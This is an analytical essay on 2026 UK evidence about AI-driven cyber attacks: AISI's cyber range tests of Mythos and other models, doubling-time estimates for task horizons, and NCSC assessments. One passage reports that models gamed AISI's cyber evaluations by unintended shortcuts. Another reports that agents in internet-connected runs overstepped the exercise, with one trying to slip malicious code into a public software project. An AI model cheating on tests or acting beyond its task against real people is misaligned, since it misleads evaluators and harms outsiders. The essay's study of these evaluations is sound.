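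Running a model ten times on one network shows how reliably it can attack that network, but reveals much less about how it would do on a different one, and more attempts would not change that. AISI had only two ranges. The first version of Mythos completed one and got stuck on the other, so generalising from either result is risky. Most of the public discussion in April of Mythos as an autonomous attacker rested on a single simulated company.

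In July, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations, a further reason for caution. A model that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut may still be counted as successful unless someone reads through what it did.

### The limits AISI gave

AISI acknowledged that its ranges are easier to attack than real networks. They lacked active defenders (people watching for an intruder and ready to throw one out) and much of the defensive software that companies commonly run. The tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. The joint assessment in July added that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. Its designers built in a way through, which a real company's network may not have.

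AISI also told Mythos to attack, so the results show what the model can do for someone who wants to break into a network. They don't measure how often it would try this on its own. AISI ran the tests without the misuse filters that developers normally apply, a practice that its *Incident Report* describes as standard in its cyber tests. An ordinary customer of GPT-5.5 would therefore have had more trouble getting it to do the same work.

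The same incident complicates the point about direction. In July AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs with access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI had set the model a hacking task, but nobody had told it to deceive strangers. AISI found no resulting harm, and acknowledged that in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

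Some limitations of the tests may have lowered the models' results. Mythos was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI's agent software was also simple, and a determined attacker might build something better. The April figures are therefore probably too low for a well-funded attacker targeting an undefended network, and too high for almost anyone attacking a defended one. It is not known how far the two errors offset each other.

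### Tests with defenders

In April, AISI promised future tests with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It was still developing them in May, and its ranges still had no defenders in July. By late October, its blog had no post devoted to results from a defended range. The closest is a July case study in which AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the live one. All the models found problems worth fixing. But the exercise was a check of AISI's own security, and it gives no success rate to compare with three in ten.

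In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on a variety of simulated networks, then repeated some of the exercises with AI defenders working at the same time. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them. In one military scenario, it took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was. On a simulated company network, the defender was useful but far from stopping the attacker. It slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier pace and cut the number of machines lost by 45%.

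Staff of two companies that sell this kind of technology co-wrote the paper, and the attacker in its tests was not Mythos, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the results. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the intruder ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had, but this didn't help because it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

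*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, produced similar results in June. The models exploited real flaws, advanced through company-like networks, and could sometimes alter their tools to get past a machine's defences. But their results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in, and they left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure.

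Newer models have not obviously closed this gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. In a separate set of tasks on evading detection, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, although Astra had improved on almost everything else. AISI's ranges did not require evasion, so if evasion really is improving more slowly than other skills, results from undefended ranges will increasingly overstate the danger to firms that watch their networks. The evasion result comes from one evaluator and a small set of tasks, so it would be unwise to base a security budget on it.

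### What follows for firms

AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. The range is a fairly realistic model of a firm that fits this description. The test had no defenders, but this is only a minor limitation if nobody is watching the firm's network.

The wide margin of error offers such a firm little reassurance either, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the compatible range, ten attempts give roughly even odds. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported that Mythos could cost five times as much as an Opus model, or about $425 per attempt. An intruder can also do a company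 plenty of harm without finishing the attack, such as when it stops at step 22.

To repeat this result in a real attack in April, criminals would have needed Mythos, which they did not have, and a way into the network, which AISI had supplied in the test. Lacking Mythos was less of an obstacle by July, when Kimi K3 completed the same range once. The need to break in first gives a badly protected firm a reason to work on keeping intruders out, since the tests suggest it could not rely on much to stop one already inside.

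The tests show much less about well-defended firms, as AISI acknowledged. Repeated attempts, which greatly help an attacker on an unwatched network, may work against it here because each noisy failure gives someone another chance to notice. The experiments with AI defenders suggest the same, but they also show that a firm should be careful about assuming it is well defended. Monitoring software is not enough if nobody responds to its alerts at night. A firm could learn more from testing its own response than from AISI's percentages.

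### "Substantially more capable"

AISI's published account is more restrained than Kendall and Jarvis's phrase, "substantially more capable at cyber offence". AISI called Mythos "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly, and reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the multi-step attacks.

The ministers' phrase fairly describes the second finding. Mythos got further than any earlier model on The Last Ones and was the first to finish it. Three completions were weak evidence at the time, but the May results made the evidence considerably stronger. In outside testing reported by The Decoder, the security firm XBOW called Mythos "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, but thought that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as good and cheaper.

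"Cyber offence", however, also covers individual skills, where Mythos's advantage was smaller and GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. The ministers weren't wrong, since they were comparing Mythos with models AISI had previously assessed, which did not yet include GPT-5.5, but the lead was short-lived. It would have been more exact to say that Mythos was substantially better at carrying a long attack through an undefended network and somewhat better at the individual tasks involved. This might also have been more useful to business leaders, because it would have shown them where defences still mattered.

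Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, described the same tests differently. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), written to companies Ofcom oversees, said AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model it had assessed before, then called this "a clear escalation in capability". AISI's post contains neither "incrementally" nor "substantially". Black may have been thinking of the single tasks, which come closer to measuring how well a model exploits vulnerabilities, and "incrementally" is defensible for them. It is too weak as a summary of the whole evaluation, and the ministers' version, though broad, is more accurate.

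## The estimate that capabilities double every four months

AISI also used its capture-the-flag tasks to estimate that AI capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Kendall and Jarvis included a version of this estimate in their letter, but gave the doubling time as four months. There appears to be no published source for the four-month figure.

### How AISI measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, devised the measure for software work, and AISI adapted it to hacking. Human time is a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

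AISI first works out how long each task in its suite takes a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks, allowing 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often the model succeeds.

The next step is to turn those success rates into a single length. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the human time a task requires, then find the length at which that chance reaches a threshold such as 50%. METR's curve has this form:

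success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The threshold greatly affects the result. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, were about 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). A curve through those two points gives the model a success rate of about 91% on ten-minute tasks and 12% on four-hour ones.

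AISI mainly uses the 80% threshold. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite, with 2.5 million tokens per task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, likewise concluded that horizons depend on the family of tasks and on the humans chosen for comparison. The shape of the curve mattered less in that study, since a different curve ranked the models in much the same order.

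Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models of their time. Such a curve doubles over a fixed period, called the doubling time. AISI called the curve "an imperfect model" of past results and warned against treating it as a prediction.

### From eight months to four

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a review of the institute's first two years of testing, gave the older figure. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at "roughly eight months, as an estimated upper bound", so it already thought that progress might be faster. The ministers left out that qualification. They also used "capabilities" loosely, but AISI had been similarly loose in the same report when it summarised its findings as performance "in some areas"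 doubling every eight months.

In February 2026 AISI lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, but it did not publish the new figure until 13 May, four weeks after the letter. Anyone checking the ministers' claim in April would have found that AISI's latest published estimate was eight months.

The two estimates also cover different periods. AISI's 4.7-month figure is based on progress from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The older chart starts in early 2023, so it also includes progress from before these models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several general measures of AI at about the time reasoning models appeared. The later starting point therefore probably explains some of the drop from 8 months to 4.7.

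Much of the change in pace was probably more than a year old by the time of the letter, but AISI had measured it only in the previous few months. Few readers of the letter could have known this. A security adviser quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* called the new rate "twice the pace recorded just months ago", which is a natural reading of the ministers' sentence.

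AISI made one other change to its method, which was to include timed attempts in the human times for the May analysis. The human times in the older chart came from experts' estimates alone. The move from a 50% threshold to an 80% one does not explain the difference between the estimates, because AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both thresholds.

The origin of "4 months" is harder to trace. techUK credited it to "AISI's latest report", but AISI does not seem to have published any report with that number, and 4.7 would normally be rounded to five. The ministers may have had a newer, unpublished estimate that included Mythos, which AISI had tested by then. This would fit their remark that cyber capabilities were accelerating "even faster than had been previously envisaged". Or someone may have dropped the fraction, which makes the change from eight months to four an exact halving.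 AISI did get four months when it applied its calculation to METR's results with Mythos included, but those results concern software tasks, and AISI published the calculation in May, after the letter.

If the ministers exaggerated how fast capabilities were growing, later evidence moved in the same direction. AISI wrote in May that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. It could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it gave no cyber doubling time that included them.

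### What the doubling times imply

A doubling time converts into growth over any period with a short formula:

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

Capabilities that double every 8 months grow by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) in twelve months. The factor is about 5.9 for a doubling time of 4.7 months, and 8 (2^3) for 4 months. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so "twice the pace" means more than twice the growth over a year.

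AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. From that starting point, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 45 minutes at the old rate, 94 minutes at AISI's revised rate and 128 minutes at the ministers' rate. Rounding 4.7 months down to 4 thus adds about half an hour after one year. It adds about eight hours after two years, when the horizons would be roughly 9 and 17 hours.

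Little in the letter depended on the exact doubling time. Even at the earlier, slower rate, the horizon nearly triples in a year, which is enough to justify the ministers' advice to plan for rapid improvement.

Mythos was well ahead of AISI's revised rate. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or about 23 months at that rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and less than eight months later AISI reported that Mythos was solving every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because AISI has described Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in cyber skills, so a fairer starting point would be higher. It also relies heavily on very few tasks.

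### How uncertain the estimate is

The six longest tasks in the suite take between 8 and 12 hours, but these lengths are uncertain because AISI has few human timings for them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap.

A perfect score on six tasks does not establish that a model meets the 80% success rate that defines the horizon. If the six were a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that solved them all could still have a true success rate as low as 54% on such tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level.

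The tasks are also too short to show where the newest models begin to fail. To estimate an 80% horizon, AISI needs some tasks that a model usually solves and some that it usually fails, but Mythos usually fails almost none of them. AISI's chart therefore gives Mythos and GPT-5.5 very wide upper margins of error, and a horizon of 12 hours would be hard to tell from one of several days.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated doubling time only if they differ proportionally between short and long tasks. If experts overestimated every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same, since it depends only on the ratio between models' horizons. If they overestimated only the long tasks, the horizons of recent models would be too high while those of older models were about right, and progress would look faster than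 it was. Underestimating only the long tasks would make progress look slower. AISI has the fewest timings for long tasks, so uneven errors like these are a real possibility.

The token cap makes the horizons too low. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, forty times the limit it uses here, and it found that recent models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so the cap probably hides some of the growth as well. AISI accepts this because without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps the comparison between models fair, but a criminal with enough money could use more tokens than it allows.

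AISI also checked whether the trend depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so four months is just outside the range. These doubling times correspond to growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year. The check is useful, but the range is not a full margin of error, because it does not allow for mistakes in the human times or for an unrepresentative set of tasks, and it covers only the period before Mythos.

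### Other estimates

The closest comparison comes from Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, which applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks and tested ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

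Lyptus's longer trend runs from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a 30-second horizon, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which have horizons of about three hours. The two doubling times come from the same research and differ mainly in where the trend begins, so a comparison like the ministers' can depend heavily on the starting date.

Lyptus used a 50% success threshold and a budget of two million tokens. Raising the budget to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend. Lyptus's researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of improvement.

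METR has estimated faster growth on software tasks, and its estimates of the doubling time have shortened. It originally put the doubling time at seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the online essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, using the 80% threshold and models from late 2024 onwards, excluding Mythos. In November 2026, METR's post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported about 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

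| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, long trend | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, recent trend | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's results, calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
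| The ministers' letter | Not stated | Not stated | 4 months | 8 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10.1 times |

The recent estimates range from about three and a half to six months. Four months was therefore a plausible figure for AI progress in April, though it was at the fast end for hacking. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because all three organisations use METR's method and test many of the same models, so any flaw in the method would affect them all. METR's tasks also cover more than software engineering. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that one of METR's main collections includes cyber security challenges.

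That paper, from February, also questioned whether METR's data showed exponential growth. METR had fitted its trend to 15 leading models and reported an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But growth that eventually levels off can look exponential until it slows, so a good fit to past models cannot rule out a slowdown. This is a fair warning about long projections, but METR's later estimate shows no slowdown so far.

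METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. It explained in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimate took people eight hours or less, and that it needed longer ones as models improved. AISI reported much the same difficulty in May.

### Longer tasks and more attacks

A doubling of the time horizon does not mean that the number of attacks or the damage they do will double. When a model's horizon goes from one hour to two, it becomes reliable at tasks that take an expert between one and two hours. How much that helps a criminal depends on whether such a task was holding them back. Someone who breaks into companies with stolen passwords may gain almost nothing, while someone who lacked only one difficult piece of code could become able to attack thousands of targets at once. Harm can therefore rise much more slowly than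 the horizon for a while, and then much faster.

Successive doublings may not even be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's software tasks, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot establish how many times better one is than another. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because "twice as many minutes" is a meaningful quantity, but many people would have understood the ministers' sentence to mean "twice as capable", which is not.

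Attackers also need access to a model, and developers restrict what outsiders can do with the best ones. Lyptus estimated that freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by about 5.7 months, which is also its estimate of the recent doubling time. On that trend, a criminal relying on downloadable models would have roughly half the time horizon of the best closed models at any given moment, and would reach the closed models' current level in less than half a year.

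The 80% threshold is stricter than necessary for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it may be too lenient for a long attack. An attack that requires five separate tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only about a third of the time if any failure ends it.

Real work is also messier than a test with a hidden flag. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research task that AI can handle. It found that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This may apply less to hacking, because an intruder can tell fairly easily whether a break-in has worked, and AI has tended to improve fastest on things that are easy to check. Naam's finding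 is still a reason to expect slower progress against real companies than on AISI's suite.

AISI wrote in May that its evidence did not show how the pace would change, when AI would reach any particular level, or how the measured skills would carry over to defended real-world systems.

### AISI's position since May

AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time. In July it used the same suite to compare downloadable models with closed ones, but it reported the difference as a lag in months, not a growth rate.

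AISI's most recent statement on the pace of progress is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. AISI reported a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" after the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Nobody was defending the network during the tests. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

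That prediction failed even though AISI had already been adjusting for faster progress. It raised its forecasts throughout 2026, but models still exceeded them, CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. AISI also saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

None of this can confirm or correct the ministers' estimate of four months. A model either breaks into Zero Energy or fails to, and success on one network does not show how long a task the model can complete. To calculate a new doubling time, AISI would need many more tasks that take experts well over 12 hours, and ideally it would time people doing them. Each timing would take a skilled professional days, and if the recent trends hold, the new tasks could become too easy to measure models' progress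 within months.

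## The National Cyber Security Centre's assessments and Richard Horne's letter

AISI can test a model in a laboratory, but it can't measure how criminals and hostile states will use it. The government relies on the NCSC to judge that, because NCSC analysts see secret intelligence as well as public evidence. Outsiders can't repeat a judgement as they could a test. But the analysts follow published rules for stating forecasts, which makes it easier to tell what they are claiming and, later, whether they were right.

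### How the NCSC makes an assessment

The NCSC Assessment team writes the forecasts. It combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It follows the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads on method for analysts across the British government. PHIA (2025) tells analysts to resist political pressure, separate evidence from assumption, consider rival explanations and state when a judgement differs from an earlier one. They must also keep a fully referenced version for audit. The NCSC publishes its AI assessments without those references, so readers cannot check the underlying evidence.

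Analysts state probabilities in fixed terms. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives their approximate meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

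PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more precise than it is. The terms are still worth checking against the scale, because something "unlikely" has up to a one in three chance of happening, which is more than many people would guess.

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound and stable its basis is. They can judge an event highly likely even when the evidence is thin. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments use the probability terms but give no confidence ratings. Such ratings would have been useful because PHIA treats a fast-changing subject as a reason for lower confidence, and AI is changing very quickly.

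### What the NCSC expected before Mythos

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or access. AI could write convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that often give a fraud away.

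The analysts expected AI to help much less with technical work. Organised criminals would get minimal help with malicious software and exploits, and nobody would get more than minimal help with moving between machines inside a network. Finding vulnerabilities would still depend on human experts. The analysts assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in AI and said this assumption needed regular review.

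The forecast period ended in January 2026. In April, AISI reported that Mythos had worked its way through an undefended simulated network by itself.

The assessment also described growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. This was a poor indicator, because attacks can increase for many reasons. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025, but the total doesn't show how much of that increase was due to AI.

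By May 2025 the NCSC's analysts had shifted their focus to vulnerabilities. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps to find flaws and write exploits for them. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a disclosed flaw, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The assessment came eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos and has held up well.

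Three other judgements from that assessment bear on the ministers' letter:

- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to arrive by 2027, and skilled people would have to stay involved.
- There was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lagged or stayed as they were.
- A "digital divide" would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that didn't. There was only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027.

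AISI's results have not refuted the judgement about automation, because completing an undefended range is some way short of an advanced attack on a real target. Even if someone carried out such an attack tomorrow, a forecast of 25% to 35% would not have been badly wrong. The divide arrived sooner, and Anthropic created one version of it in April 2026 with Project Glasswing.

The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely". Kendall and Jarvis could have quoted this when they told businesses that AI was advancing faster than people had envisaged. But it is nearly worthless as a forecast, because the analysts did not define a surprise and something in this field would always qualify as one.

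### The joint post with AISI

Shortly before the ministers published their open letter, the NCSC and AISI published a joint blog post on preparing for frontier AI. AISI had just reported on attacks by AI agents. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the post as a counterpart to that research. The post contains a warning about attackers and a plan for defenders.

The warning came from AISI's tests of seven models on two cyber ranges. According to *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, an online summary of the post, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 18 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company. Each run cost £65. A human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack. If the steps were equally long, which they aren't, the model did the equivalent of each hour of expert work for about £8.

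Some of these numbers differ from those AISI published with its Mythos results in April, which said Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and estimated the human time at about 20 hours. The figure of 18 steps may come from the best run or a different set of attempts. The cost matches AISI's figure of about $85. On either set of figures, a commercially available model could get about halfway through the attack for less than £100.

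The authors proposed that defenders use AI to harden systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. They were cautious about automated responses because a mistaken one can do more damage than the attack. They also argued that defenders can "shape the battlefield", a phrase quoted in *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. A company can rearrange and monitor its own network, while an intruder has to work with whatever is there and stay hidden.

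This reverses the familiar complaint that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time, which Oliver Simonnet of the security firm CultureAI repeated in IT Security Guru. The complaint is true of the initial break-in, since an attacker needs only one way in. But once the attacker is inside, a single alert is enough to expose them, provided that the organisation has set up alerts and someone is monitoring them.

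### Horne's letter to the *Financial Times*

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sent his letter to the *Financial Times* on 15 April, the day the ministers published theirs. He mainly argued that AI would make it "easier, faster and cheaper to discover and exploit weaknesses" (quoted in Thomas Murray's *UK Government Warns Businesses on Growing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Attackers had previously needed more time, skill or resources to find those weaknesses.

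Horne thought the long-run effect could be good. Digital Watch, summarising the version on the NCSC's site, reports that the benefit depends on technology suppliers using AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout a product's life. Anthropic's researchers had similarly argued that cheap bug-hunting should favour whoever gets to search first, which is normally the supplier.

The transition is dangerous because businesses run on software written before these tools existed, and attackers can search it too. Horne warned that organisations without proper safeguards would be increasingly exposed, and that the pressure to install patches quickly would grow. He asked firms to cut unnecessary exposure to attack, apply updates rapidly, and watch for malicious activity and respond to it fast. He said leaders and boards had to champion this work because he saw cyber risk as business risk. He recommended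 the NCSC's guidance and Cyber Essentials, much as the ministers did.

The weakest part of the argument is the condition about suppliers. Fixing old products costs money and seldom wins customers. The NCSC's own chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial incentive to do it, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AI makes it cheaper to find flaws, but suppliers still have to write, test and distribute the fixes, and somebody has to be willing to pay for that. If Whitehouse was right, the good outcome Horne describes probably needs regulation or liability as well as better tools.

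### The two letters compared

Kendall and Jarvis wrote to every business leader in the country and based their case on AISI's tests and the doubling figure. Horne's argument is about what happens when finding flaws gets cheaper, so it doesn't depend on Mythos or on any particular growth rate. His letter would need no changes if Anthropic had exaggerated or if capabilities were doubling every six months, but the ministers would have to correct theirs.

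The ministers mainly emphasised skill, saying that models could do work that had required rare expertise. Horne listed time and resources as well as skill, which leaves open the possibility that AI may mainly help attackers who were already competent to do more. IT Security Guru reports that he also expected AI to lower the barrier for less-skilled attackers.

Horne also gave software suppliers a role. The ministers asked firms to get certified and to press their suppliers to meet the same standard, but they made no request of software makers about product quality. They also did not mention that AI could help defenders. They listed outdated software among several common weaknesses, while Horne made faster patching the most urgent task. His letter would have been more useful to a head of IT deciding what to do immediately, while the ministers' letter was better suited to a small firm without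 one because it gave specific things to sign up for.

The ministers and Horne differed more on who carries out the worst attacks. Kendall and Jarvis opened by attributing the most serious ones to "a small number of highly skilled criminals". A week later Horne told the CYBERUK conference that most of the gravest incidents came directly or indirectly from states, including China, Iran and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*. He added that criminal threats such as ransomware (software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays) were still the most common risk. Criminals were therefore the right concern for the ordinary firms the ministers were addressing, but the ministers' account of past serious attacks was incomplete.

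Neither letter is an intelligence assessment. Horne wrote that AI "will" have these effects, whereas the NCSC's analysts would have written "almost certainly" and given a time period. He was trying to persuade people to act, which is reasonable for the head of a defensive agency, but his words don't have defined meanings like the terms in the table above.

### "Warning shots"

On 22 April, the day of the CYBERUK speech, Horne told Sky News that models such as Mythos were "warning shots" about the danger of powerful AI. *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that Horne wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency". But he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities".

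This is compatible with Anthropic's advertising of thousands of previously unknown flaws, because Horne was distinguishing a new flaw from a new kind of attack. A burglar who finds an unlocked window that nobody had noticed is still climbing through a window. The same defences remain relevant, which is why Horne and the ministers could recommend familiar measures. A firm is still at risk, however, if an attacker finds a flaw in its software before the manufacturer does.

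Horne named three weaknesses that AI would expose: systems whose owners had not installed updates, badly written code from software producers, and obsolete technology that can no longer be patched. He said the time for applying critical patches, previously days, was "coming down to minutes". Faster patching addresses only the first of these weaknesses. Owners of obsolete machines have to replace them or disconnect them from the network. Patching within minutes is also difficult for firms that test updates before installing them, which many do because a bad update can halt the business.

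Horne was more hopeful in his CYBERUK speech. He said advanced AI tools could be a "net positive" for security if their makers secured them against misuse, according to Tidy's preview of the speech, *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*. AI developers, rather than software suppliers, would have to meet this second condition.

### From April to the Annual Review

The NCSC's warnings became more specific over the next six months. On 1 May Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovered old flaws in quick succession. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes him attributing the danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". This is closer to the May 2025 assessment, in which skilled people were still in charge, than to the ministers' opening paragraph.

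In April Horne told Sky that AI was not yet a national security threat. In a June lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, he said that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in the ageing technology of critical national infrastructure, the systems behind services such as power and hospitals. He had also begun to connect AI with war, warning that vulnerabilities tolerated today "will be exploited in conflict tomorrow".

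Published accounts disagree about how probable the NCSC thought this was. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* uses "likely", defined as a probability of 55% to 75%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) uses "highly likely", defined as 80% to 90%. The two terms look interchangeable to most readers, and defining them is of limited use if the people passing on a judgement don't know the definitions exist.

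The NCSC published its Annual Review on 3 November. At the launch, Horne called an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents a "real prospect", and Martin reports that Horne meant in the coming months. Horne said this was because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a once unimaginable scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". His April letter made the same argument over a much longer timescale. In the review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028, and expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

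Most of what had changed since April was the evidence from defenders. Martin reports that Horne cited large technology companies fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the Linux kernel project patching more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the NCSC had looked at how attackers used AI in real incidents and found no case in which it enabled a new class of attack. Horne's April description of the models had therefore held up over half a year of incidents. His forecast of a surge was supported by good evidence that exploitable flaws existed, but there was little evidence yet that attackers were exploiting more of them.

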